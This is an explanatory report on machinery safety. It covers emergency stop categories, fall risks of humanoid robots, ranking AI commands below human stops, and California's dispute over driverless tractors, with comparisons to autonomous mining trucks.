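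Stopping the belt in an oven can be dangerous if the heater stays on. Suppose the belt carries plastic panels that warm by 2 °C a second. If it stops when the panels are at 150 °C, they reach 400 °C in just over two minutes and may catch fire. The stop must therefore cut the heating, and the belt may have to keep running until the oven is empty. The European Commission notes that an emergency stop should leave certain functions on where safety requires it, such as cooling systems and dust extractors.

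A machine that has trapped someone may need to move again to release them. Spring-loaded brakes that grip when the power fails will stop a heavy arm from falling, but if the arm has pinned someone, they will also keep it pressed against the person's chest. An emergency stop may therefore have to trigger a protective movement. The European Commission gives the example of opening a point where a body part may be caught. The machine's instructions must also describe how to rescue people immediately and gently.

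Reversing a machine isn't always the safest way to free someone it has trapped. A robot that has pinned someone against a rack can back away if nobody is behind it. But rollers that have drawn in a sleeve may tear skin as they turn back, so it is better to move the rollers apart. The designer therefore has to work out a release movement for each place where the machine could trap someone, rather than rely on reversing the AI's last action.

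Perez describes the same problem in larger systems. An abrupt shutdown at a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to stop the plant in a fixed order. Stopping one train affects others on the network. Pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure its riders.

### Stop categories

Electrical engineers distinguish three kinds of stop by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the definitions from the European version of the international standard IEC 60204-1.

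| Category | What happens to the power | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to the actuators at once | A small fan that coasts harmlessly |
| 1 | The actuators keep power until the machine has stopped, then lose it | A vehicle that brakes with its motors |
| 2 | The actuators stop the machine and keep their power | An arm that holds a part between two steps |

A Category 0 stop doesn't depend on a controller, but a heavy vehicle may roll further when it coasts than when it brakes under power. Category 1 stops the movement in an orderly way, as long as the controller works during the stop. Category 2 keeps everything in position, but an electrical fault could start the machine again, so Annex III requires the machine to monitor and maintain the standstill. The European Commission counts this monitoring as a safety-related part of the control system.

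The engineering article *Stop Categories* says that the emergency stop standard, ISO 13850, and IEC 60204-1 allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. It recommends category 2 for ordinary stops on machines that need power to stay safe, and says that one Canadian standard permits category 2 for emergency stops as well. ISO 13850 also requires the emergency stop to override every other function in every mode, but without impairing functions such as the release of trapped people.

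Emergency stops are limited to categories 0 and 1, but the European Commission accepts that some components may need power even after the machine has stopped, for instance to prevent parts from falling. A crane's emergency stop can cut power to the hoist and travel motors but leave the lifting magnet on. Holding the load mechanically is better where possible, because a brake or clamp that grips without power also works in a blackout.

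IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the current base edition of IEC 60204-1, includes requirements on *safe torque off*, a function in modern drives that stops a motor from producing any turning force without disconnecting it from the mains. This reliably prevents a restart, but it also means the motor can't hold up a load. If an AI planner has raised a casting to head height, the machine needs a mechanical brake to hold the casting up when safe torque off activates.

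### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. Suppose it weighs 70 kg, is 1.7 metres tall and topples like a rigid pole when a category 0 stop cuts its power. The fall releases about 580 joules, roughly seven times the energy of the casting robot's arm at 2 metres per second, and the head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A worker who presses the emergency stop because the robot's hand has come too close could bring the robot down on themselves.

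A category 1 stop is a better match. The robot freezes its arms at once, lowers itself to its knees, and cuts the power when it can no longer fall. But kneeling depends on balance control, and a fault in the balance control may be why someone pressed the button. A maker could add a second, simpler controller that can only lower the robot, and fit dampers in the joints so that the robot folds slowly if that controller fails too. Until tests show that this works, people would have to stay out of reach of a fall, at least 1.7 metres from the robot's feet, plus the length of anything it is carrying.

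Under section 1.2.6 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, a loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation, and no moving part may fall. The general rule against hazardous situations plainly covers a machine that collapses, although the legislators were probably thinking of parts that drop off or slide down a machine. Where a machine needs power to stop safely, the European Commission suggests stored energy or a reserve supply. A humanoid could carry a small second battery with enough charge for the robot to kneel.

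Standards for such robots are still being drafted. The original proposal, in MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, stated that no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* and describes the loss of stability as the new challenge. The text has since become a committee draft, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

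The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots, including humanoids, whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A second part is to cover integrating these robots into workplaces, which is where distances between robots and people may matter most. ISO's public summary doesn't cover what an emergency stop should do, so buyers who need a humanoid before the standard is ready will have to ask the maker how it falls in an emergency stop.

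### Which command wins

A machine with AI, safety functions and several people at the controls needs a fixed ranking of commands. Machinery law settles parts of it. The selected mode overrides all other modes, but not the emergency stop. A stop command has priority over a start command, so one worker can't cancel a colleague's stop, and a jammed start button can't block it. Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. A consistent order for the rest would be:

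1. The emergency stop, with any movements needed to free or protect people.
2. The safety functions of the selected mode, such as person detection in automatic mode or the crawling speed limit in recovery mode.
3. A person's ordinary stop.
4. A person's other commands, such as a slower speed, another route or movement while they hold a button.
5. The AI's optimisation of routes, speeds and output.

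The AI detector belongs at the second level and the AI planner at the fifth, even if both run on the same computer. Commands therefore rank by what they do, whether or not they come from AI. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for critical infrastructure such as power grids, arguing that neither full automation nor simple human override is enough. Automation should handle actions that are too fast for people, provided safeguards assure its safety, while people set the goals and limits and approve high-consequence decisions. One system may need several of these arrangements at once.

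A law about human oversight can reasonably rank a detector above a person, because people set the detector's limits when they designed the vehicle, with more time and information than a supervisor has during a night shift. The supervisor can still send a technician to change the mode, which replaces one set of safety functions with another. The ranking only rules out removing the detector and putting nothing in its place.

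A detector has stopped a vehicle in front of a sheet of plastic, and the supervisor in the office orders the vehicle to start. The detector has priority over that order, so the vehicle stays where it is. A technician goes to the aisle, finds nobody there and selects recovery mode. A speed limit of 0.2 metres per second now replaces the detector at the second level of priority. The technician holds the button while the vehicle creeps past the plastic, and then the detector takes over again.

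In a second case, a worker pulls the emergency cord beside the oven belt just as the AI calculates that stopping now will ruin 40 panels. The AI cannot override the cord. The belt stops because the worker's sleeve may be caught in it, and the same command cuts the heater and opens the hood so that the panels cool. The maker had to decide beforehand that the cord would stop the belt at once, whereas an ordinary stop from the control room would first run the oven empty. If the AI could delay the emergency stop until the panels were out, saving them would take priority over protecting the worker's arm.

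An emergency stop can make a robot less safe if it interrupts a movement that is freeing someone. For example, a robot's force sensor may detect that the arm is pressing a person against a pallet, and the arm begins to back away. A colleague thinks the arm is hurting the person and hits the emergency stop. If the stop freezes the arm, the person stays pinned. The emergency stop should instead cancel the robot's task, let the short release movement finish, and then cut the power. This is safe only if the movement is slow, follows a path the designer has checked, and ends by itself. If the force sensor's signal has been lost, the arm should halt and the colleague should release the brakes by hand.

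### Overruling a false stop

A person must sometimes be able to override a stop that the machine should not have made. Suppose smoke drifts into a warehouse, the detector registers it as a person, and a loaded vehicle stops across a fire exit. The blocked exit puts people at risk, but if nobody may ever override a safety function, the vehicle will stay there until the smoke clears.

Reduced speed and hold-to-run control, in which the machine moves only while someone holds the control, address most of this objection. At 0.2 metres per second, the vehicle clears a three-metre exit in 15 seconds. If somebody steps in front of it and the technician takes a second to let go, a vehicle that slows by 1.5 metres per second every second stops within about 21 centimetres. At its normal speed of 1.5 metres per second, it would need 2.25 metres to stop. Many robot controls also use a three-position switch,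 which stops the machine if the operator lets go or clenches their hand in panic.

Slow movement can still crush someone. A two-tonne vehicle creeping towards a rack doesn't hit hard, but its motors keep pushing until something stops them. Recovery mode therefore also needs a limit on the driving force and a bumper that cuts the drive on contact.

The answer also depends on a trained person being nearby, and there may not be one at night or in a fire. The maker can prepare for that by programming the planner to hold the vehicle back until there is room to cross the exit completely. A smaller vehicle could have a brake release that lets anyone push it aside. Both measures are more dependable than giving a remote supervisor a button that turns off the detector.

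Each use of recovery mode can also show how the detector is performing. The log that Annex III requires serves only to prove conformity, so a manufacturer who wants to learn from false stops needs a separate record of the place, the time and the camera image. If technicians keep having to recover vehicles beside the same roll of shiny wrapping, moving the roll will improve safety more than a better override would.

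## What driverless tractors and mining trucks show

California has required an operator at the controls of moving farm machinery since about 1960, and makers of driverless tractors have sought an exception since 2018. Mining companies avoided much of this dispute over operators by keeping people away from their driverless trucks.

### California's operator rule

The rule is section 3441(b) of Title 8, the state's workplace safety code. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, any self-propelled farm machine needs an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever its own engine or motor is moving it. The operator may stand elsewhere on the vehicle if the necessary controls are there too. The operator may leave the vehicle only if it follows a furrow at no more than 2 miles per hour, and must then stay within 10 feet of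 the controls, with a good view of the machine's course and of any workers nearby.

The requirement's current wording dates from 1977. Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, traces the requirement back to about 1960 and notes that federal safety law has no equivalent. Berg was a deputy chief of Cal/OSHA, which enforces the code, while a separate Standards Board writes the rules. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the requirement was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors.

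Steering an ordinary tractor gives the operator a reason to keep looking ahead. If the tractor steers itself, the same rule leaves the operator with a long, uneventful watch, the kind of task in which vigilance research has found that attention declines.

The rule fits some machines badly. GUSS, a driverless orchard sprayer made in California, has no driving position. When staff of the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board evaluated the first petition, they noted that the sprayer had no onboard "vehicular controls" for anyone to stand at, and that one remote operator supervised up to ten sprayers.

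### The first petition and the Monarch trial

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to permit highly automated farm machines. In *Petition 571*, AEM explained that many of these machines need to work close to people. The board refused in May 2019. In its proposed decision, it cited accidents with automated road vehicles as a sign that the technology needed refinement, but it saw merit in having an advisory committee discuss how to protect workers.

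Cal/OSHA then negotiated a trial with Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors. On 6 August 2021, after nineteen months of talks, the agency approved a *temporary experimental variance*, a limited exemption for gathering evidence. The variance covered three named tractors at two vineyards. It had three stages, and Monarch could move to the next only if there had been no injuries, accidents or close calls.

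| Stage | Minimum length | Where the operator was | Duty to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 hours or one year, whichever was later | On the tractor | Present at all times |
| 2 | Another 500 hours, with all four seasons covered by the end | Elsewhere on the site | Check the video at every alert and twice an hour |
| 3 | None stated | Elsewhere on the site | Monitor the video, with no interval stated |

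Stage 2 resembles the EU's supervisory function because the video always had to be available, but the operator didn't have to watch it continuously. The wording for stage 3 could mean either occasional checks or continuous watching.

The tractor could travel at no more than 5 km/h, or about 1.4 metres per second. It had to give a warning when it detected someone 5 to 10 metres ahead, brake when they were 2 to 5 metres away, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 metres). If it failed to brake, the remote operator had to stop it.

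If the tractor fails to brake 5 metres from a person and the operator takes 2 seconds to react, it travels 2.8 metres in that time. If it then decelerates at 1.5 m/s², it stops about 1.6 metres from the person, which breaks the 7-foot limit but avoids a collision. The low speed makes the operator a useful backup. The warning also helps, because the tractor takes 3.6 seconds to go from 10 metres away to 5.

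That backup depends on the tractor detecting the person. If the cameras miss someone crouching under a vine, the tractor sends no alert, and the operator may not be due to check the video for another half hour. The variance had other safeguards for this case, including emergency stop buttons on three sides of the tractor, but several relied on the workers. Everyone entering the field had to wear a high-visibility vest, and nobody could lie down there or listen to music on headphones while the tractor was driving itself. Such rules are reasonable in a trial, but they would come last under the EU's principles of safety integration.

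Under the variance, after an emergency stop or automatic braking, the remote operator had to speak to someone beside the tractor before moving it, to make sure nobody was in danger of being run over. Operators also had to learn how to free a person pinned underneath. Both conditions put a trained person at the machine when a camera view is least adequate.

### Why 590 hours were not enough

In December 2021, before the trial had finished, Monarch asked the board to let driver-optional tractors work anywhere in the state, under conditions modelled on the variance. The manufacturer would certify that its technology had passed the safety stages.

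Monarch supplied data from 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Berg concluded that this was too little data to show the tractor was as safe as one with a person at the controls.

A simple calculation supports him. At 95 percent confidence, 590 hours without an injury show only that the rate is below about one injury every 197 hours. A tractor that injured ten people in a 2,000-hour working year would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 590 hours without hurting anyone. The injury record could not rule out a rate that high, though nobody thought Monarch's tractor was that dangerous.

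The tractor detected people 40,498 times, more than once a minute, but that count excludes anyone it missed. To measure misses, Monarch would have needed an independent record of everyone who came near, from an observer or a second set of sensors. It is also unclear how many different people or encounters the detections represent.

When Cal/OSHA staff visited the trial on 17 February 2022, they found that workers had been removed from the field where the tractor was being tested. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to see whether the tractor avoided people. Cal/OSHA had also counted 500 hours from June 2020 to August 2021 towards stage 1, in which a trained operator rode on the tractor. If the 590 hours included those 500, the operator could have intervened during most of the recorded time.

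Cal/OSHA wanted data from more seasons, crops and terrain. Dust can block a camera, humidity can fog its lens, heat and cold can affect sensors and computers, and mud changes how well the wheels grip. Rollovers are the leading cause of tractor deaths, and Monarch promoted a tilt sensor that shuts the tractor off before it rolls over. The variance barred autonomous driving on the sloping parts of one of the two vineyards, which was prudent but limited what the trial could show about the sensor.

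The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected the petition by four votes to three on 16 June 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). Its *Petition Decisions* lists both petitions, 571 and 596, as denied. Several members objected that the trial had not involved farmworker unions or other labour groups. The chair, David Thomas, insisted that representative workers had to take part at some point, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. His objection was partly about fairness, but it also bears on the evidence, because farmworkers know how people behave around a tractor and which near misses nobody reports.

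### Driverless machines in empty fields

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA permitted some driverless work without changing the rule. It said in a memorandum that driverless machines may run in a field with no employees, because such a field is not a workplace under its authority. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) describes how this helps GUSS. Workers already stay out of an orchard during spraying because of the chemicals, and one person in a pickup truck beside the field monitors up to eight sprayers on a laptop.

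The sprayers move at about 2 miles per hour. They detect people and obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a bumper shuts off the engine and locks the brakes on contact. They also pause within 30 feet of a special vest that supervisors wear. The vest is a good safeguard for supervisors, who have the most reason to approach a sprayer, but it doesn't protect a neighbour who wanders in without one.

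This arrangement addresses part of Orgalim's complaint about driverless machines, since the grower doesn't need a separate person to watch each one. It also removes a person from a dangerous job. Gary Thompson of GUSS calls ordinary spraying tedious work, mostly done at night with chemicals all around the driver.

The exception is of little use to growers whose crews have to be in the field. Workers walk beside tractors and trailers when they harvest lettuce or broccoli and when they lay irrigation pipe. It also isn't clear when a field counts as empty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported on six driverless robots that treat grapevines near Hopland with ultraviolet light at night, while a person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, thought this was consistent with the empty-field reading, but Cal/OSHA had not confirmed it. The person controlling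 the robots is presumably at work too, so the answer may depend on how close that person stands to them.

### The dispute over a new rule

On 21 November 2024 the board ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee and plan how to collect data (Neidhardt, 2025, *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting*). Manufacturers, growers, unions, farmworker groups, engineers and regulators met three times between March and August 2025. They found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary ones.

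Staff then gave the board four options:

- Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following California's rules for driverless cars.
- Require Cal/OSHA to approve each autonomous machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
- Leave the rule alone and rely on existing tools such as variances.

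Farm groups and manufacturers criticised the first three as too restrictive. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers warned that hundreds of applications could overwhelm Cal/OSHA. AEM's *California Advocacy* estimated that approval modelled on the rules for cars could take close to a decade. Connie Bowen, an investor, said that start-ups raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail while waiting for a permit. These are serious objections to a slow approval process, but none concerns whether a given tractor detects people reliably.

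Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau made the stronger point that the rules are inconsistent, because similar machines already run without riders in parks and along roadsides, where the farm rule doesn't apply. He also argued that regulators should compare autonomous machines with current practice, not an unachievable ideal. That is the right comparison, but it requires figures for both autonomous and human-operated machines.

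Labour representatives wanted more evidence first, and Rob Carrion of the Operating Engineers union asked for information on incidents and near misses. Christina Shupe, then the board's executive officer, had earlier argued for caution. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA official defends driverless tractor ban before stepping down* reports that she warned a manufacturer that quality control tends to slip as competition increases. This is a reason to keep checking machines after approval, since a good prototype shows little about a cheaper model five years later. Labour advocates have also raised job losses, but Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* notes that these are outside Cal/OSHA's authority.

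The option for light machines has some basis in physics, because a lighter machine carries less kinetic energy at the same speed. The Hopland robots weigh about 900 pounds (408 kg), roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig. At 2 miles per hour, one carries about 160 joules, against some 1,600 for the tractor and rig. Such a robot would also need a limit on its driving force, as the warehouse vehicle's recovery mode does.

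The board made no decision in November 2025, and its chair, Joe Alioto, described the staff report as purely informational. That same month, Monarch laid off 97 workers. Monarch's variance was due to end on 6 August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. By 31 August 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice, the board had published no notice of rulemaking and had not put the subject on any of its agendas that year. The 1977 sentence therefore remained in force, and the main way to avoid it was to run tractors in empty fields.

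Miiller calls this an impasse because unions want data from Californian farms and existing law prevents anyone from collecting it. This is true of machines working unattended near employees, unless Cal/OSHA grants a variance. But a manufacturer can collect data without running an unattended tractor near workers. It can let a tractor drive itself with an operator on board, which satisfies section 3441(b), and record every person the tractor detects or misses. The manufacturer can also place dummies among the vines at dusk, in dust and on slopes. If the tractor recognises all of 3,000 varied and independent dummy placements, the manufacturer can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand under those conditions.

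Such tests can't show how people behave once the driver has gone. Workers may come to trust the tractor and step in front of it, with nobody on board to signal to. Only a trial with workers present can measure this, so emptying the field was an important limitation.

### The standard for autonomous farm machines

Little wants the board to accept machines that meet international safety standards. The one Monarch's petition drew on was ISO 18497, in its 2018 edition. Berg summarises its minimum requirements. An autonomous machine must:

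- detect and locate people and other obstacles
- know its own position well enough to stay inside the working area
- make sure the hazard zone is clear before it moves
- give an alarm and enter its safe state when an obstacle is in that zone
- let a local or remote operator stop and start autonomous operation
- allow adequate supervision by that operator

The standard thus requires both automatic protection and a person who can stop the machine, though that person may be remote. It is also *performance-based*, meaning it sets the results and leaves the means to the manufacturer. Two tractors could therefore both have a system "capable of" detecting people, yet one could miss someone behind leaves far more often than the other. A regulator that accepted the standard would still need to decide which tests count as proof. ISO replaced the 2018 edition with a four-part series in 2024, so a Californian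 rule that copied Monarch's conditions would now be based on an outdated edition.

### How mines keep people and trucks apart

When the board reopened the question in November 2024, AEM cited nine million miles driven by autonomous mining trucks, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. But few farms could copy the conditions in which those trucks operate.

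In the open-pit iron ore mines of Western Australia, driverless haul trucks carry rock along private roads from the shovels to the crushers or dumps. Mine operators decide who may enter the autonomous area and train them first. People on foot normally stay out. Staffed vehicles, such as graders and water carts, carry positioning equipment so that the control system can track them and route trucks around them. Each truck also has sensors to help it avoid obstacles.

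Control-room staff assign trucks to shovels, close roads, and stop trucks when necessary. Each controller looks after many trucks and doesn't drive them with a joystick. The job resembles the EU's supervisory function in these respects, although a mine controller can also change where trucks go.

Western Australia has had a code of practice for mobile autonomous mining since 2015. The international standard for autonomous machines in mining and earth-moving, ISO 17757, covers the supporting systems and infrastructure as well as the vehicle. This scope makes sense because a wrong map can make a truck dangerous even if its brakes work perfectly.

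Suppose a planner reroutes an empty truck through a junction, and the driver of an oncoming water cart doesn't know about the change. The truck turns across the cart's path at 40 km/h when the cart is 30 metres away. If the truck's sensors react in half a second and it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 36 metres to stop, so it hits the cart. If the truck relied on a controller who took 5 seconds to respond, it would need about 86 metres. The cart's driver might swerve, but had no reason to expect the turn.

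The planner could have prevented this collision a few minutes earlier by holding back the new route until every driver in the area had acknowledged it. Closer watching from the control room would not have prevented it. The mine could also make trucks give way at any junction when a staffed vehicle is nearby. For heavy, fast machines, useful human intervention often comes before the machine moves and depends on telling people what the machine is about to do.

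### From the mine to the factory floor

| | Mine | Farm field | Shared factory floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be there | Authorised staff, mostly in vehicles | Seasonal crews, neighbours, passers-by | Employees, contractors, visitors |
| How the machine finds people | Reported vehicle positions, plus sensors | Mostly sensors | Mostly sensors |
| Training | Everyone who enters | Varies by farm and season | Regular staff, less often visitors |
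| People on foot near the machine | Rare | Common at harvest | Normal |

In some ways, a factory resembles a mine more than a field does. It has walls, level floors and a permanent workforce, and its managers can decide where vehicles run. But people on foot share the aisles all day, usually without transmitters, so driverless vehicles have to recognise each of them with their own sensors. Mine operators try hardest to avoid depending on that ability.

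The miles driven by mining trucks are therefore weak evidence of how well they detect pedestrians. Suppose nobody had been hurt in those nine million miles and the trucks averaged 15 miles per hour. They would have worked for 600,000 hours, enough to show an injury rate below about one in 200,000 hours. That would be a good record for the whole system of gates, training, positioning and trucks. But if the trucks met a pedestrian only a few dozen times, the record would be almost no evidence of whether they stop for one.

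A factory can copy the way mines separate people from driverless vehicles. If a manufacturer gives its vehicles a fenced lane with interlocked gates, the mining record becomes much more relevant, because the vehicles no longer depend on recognising people in normal operation. The lane takes up floor space and reduces flexibility, and a grower with a crew spread across forty acres of lettuce can't use one.

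### Comparing driven and driverless machines fairly

John Shutske, an agricultural safety engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, advised California's committee on what to measure. He considers hours of operation only a start. In his view, regulators also need to know what situations the machine encountered, how its safety functions performed, whether there were close calls, and whether the difficult conditions recorded match those on real farms. He suggests that manufacturers pool anonymised data by task and type of sensor, for example lidar on tractors that till soil. Pooling would help a small company whose three tractors could never accumulate enough hours alone.

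The invented figures below show why hours can mislead. They compare 100,000 hours of the same work with driven and driverless tractors.

| | Driven | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to drivers | 3 | 0 |
| Injuries to people nearby | 1 | 2 |
| Total injuries | 4 | 2 |
| Encounters with people nearby | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Encounters per injury to someone nearby | 500,000 | 25,000 |

Judged by total injuries, the driverless tractor is twice as safe, and Little would have a good case for it. For people nearby it is twice as dangerous, and they may not be the people who benefit from its advantages. Per encounter it is twenty times as dangerous. It has only two injuries because growers mostly used it in empty fields, and if the state allowed it among harvest crews on the strength of its hourly record, injuries could rise sharply. (Real counts this small would also be too uncertain to support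 a decision.)

A fair comparison therefore needs records from driven machines doing the same task in the same crop or aisle, with the same definition of an encounter, such as a person within 10 metres of a moving machine. Driven tractors rarely collect such data, but a manufacturer could fit its cameras to them and log how often people come close and how often the driver brakes late. This would give Cal/OSHA the baseline it lacked in 2022, when it asked Monarch to prove equal safety to a human operator although nobody had measured human operators' performance.
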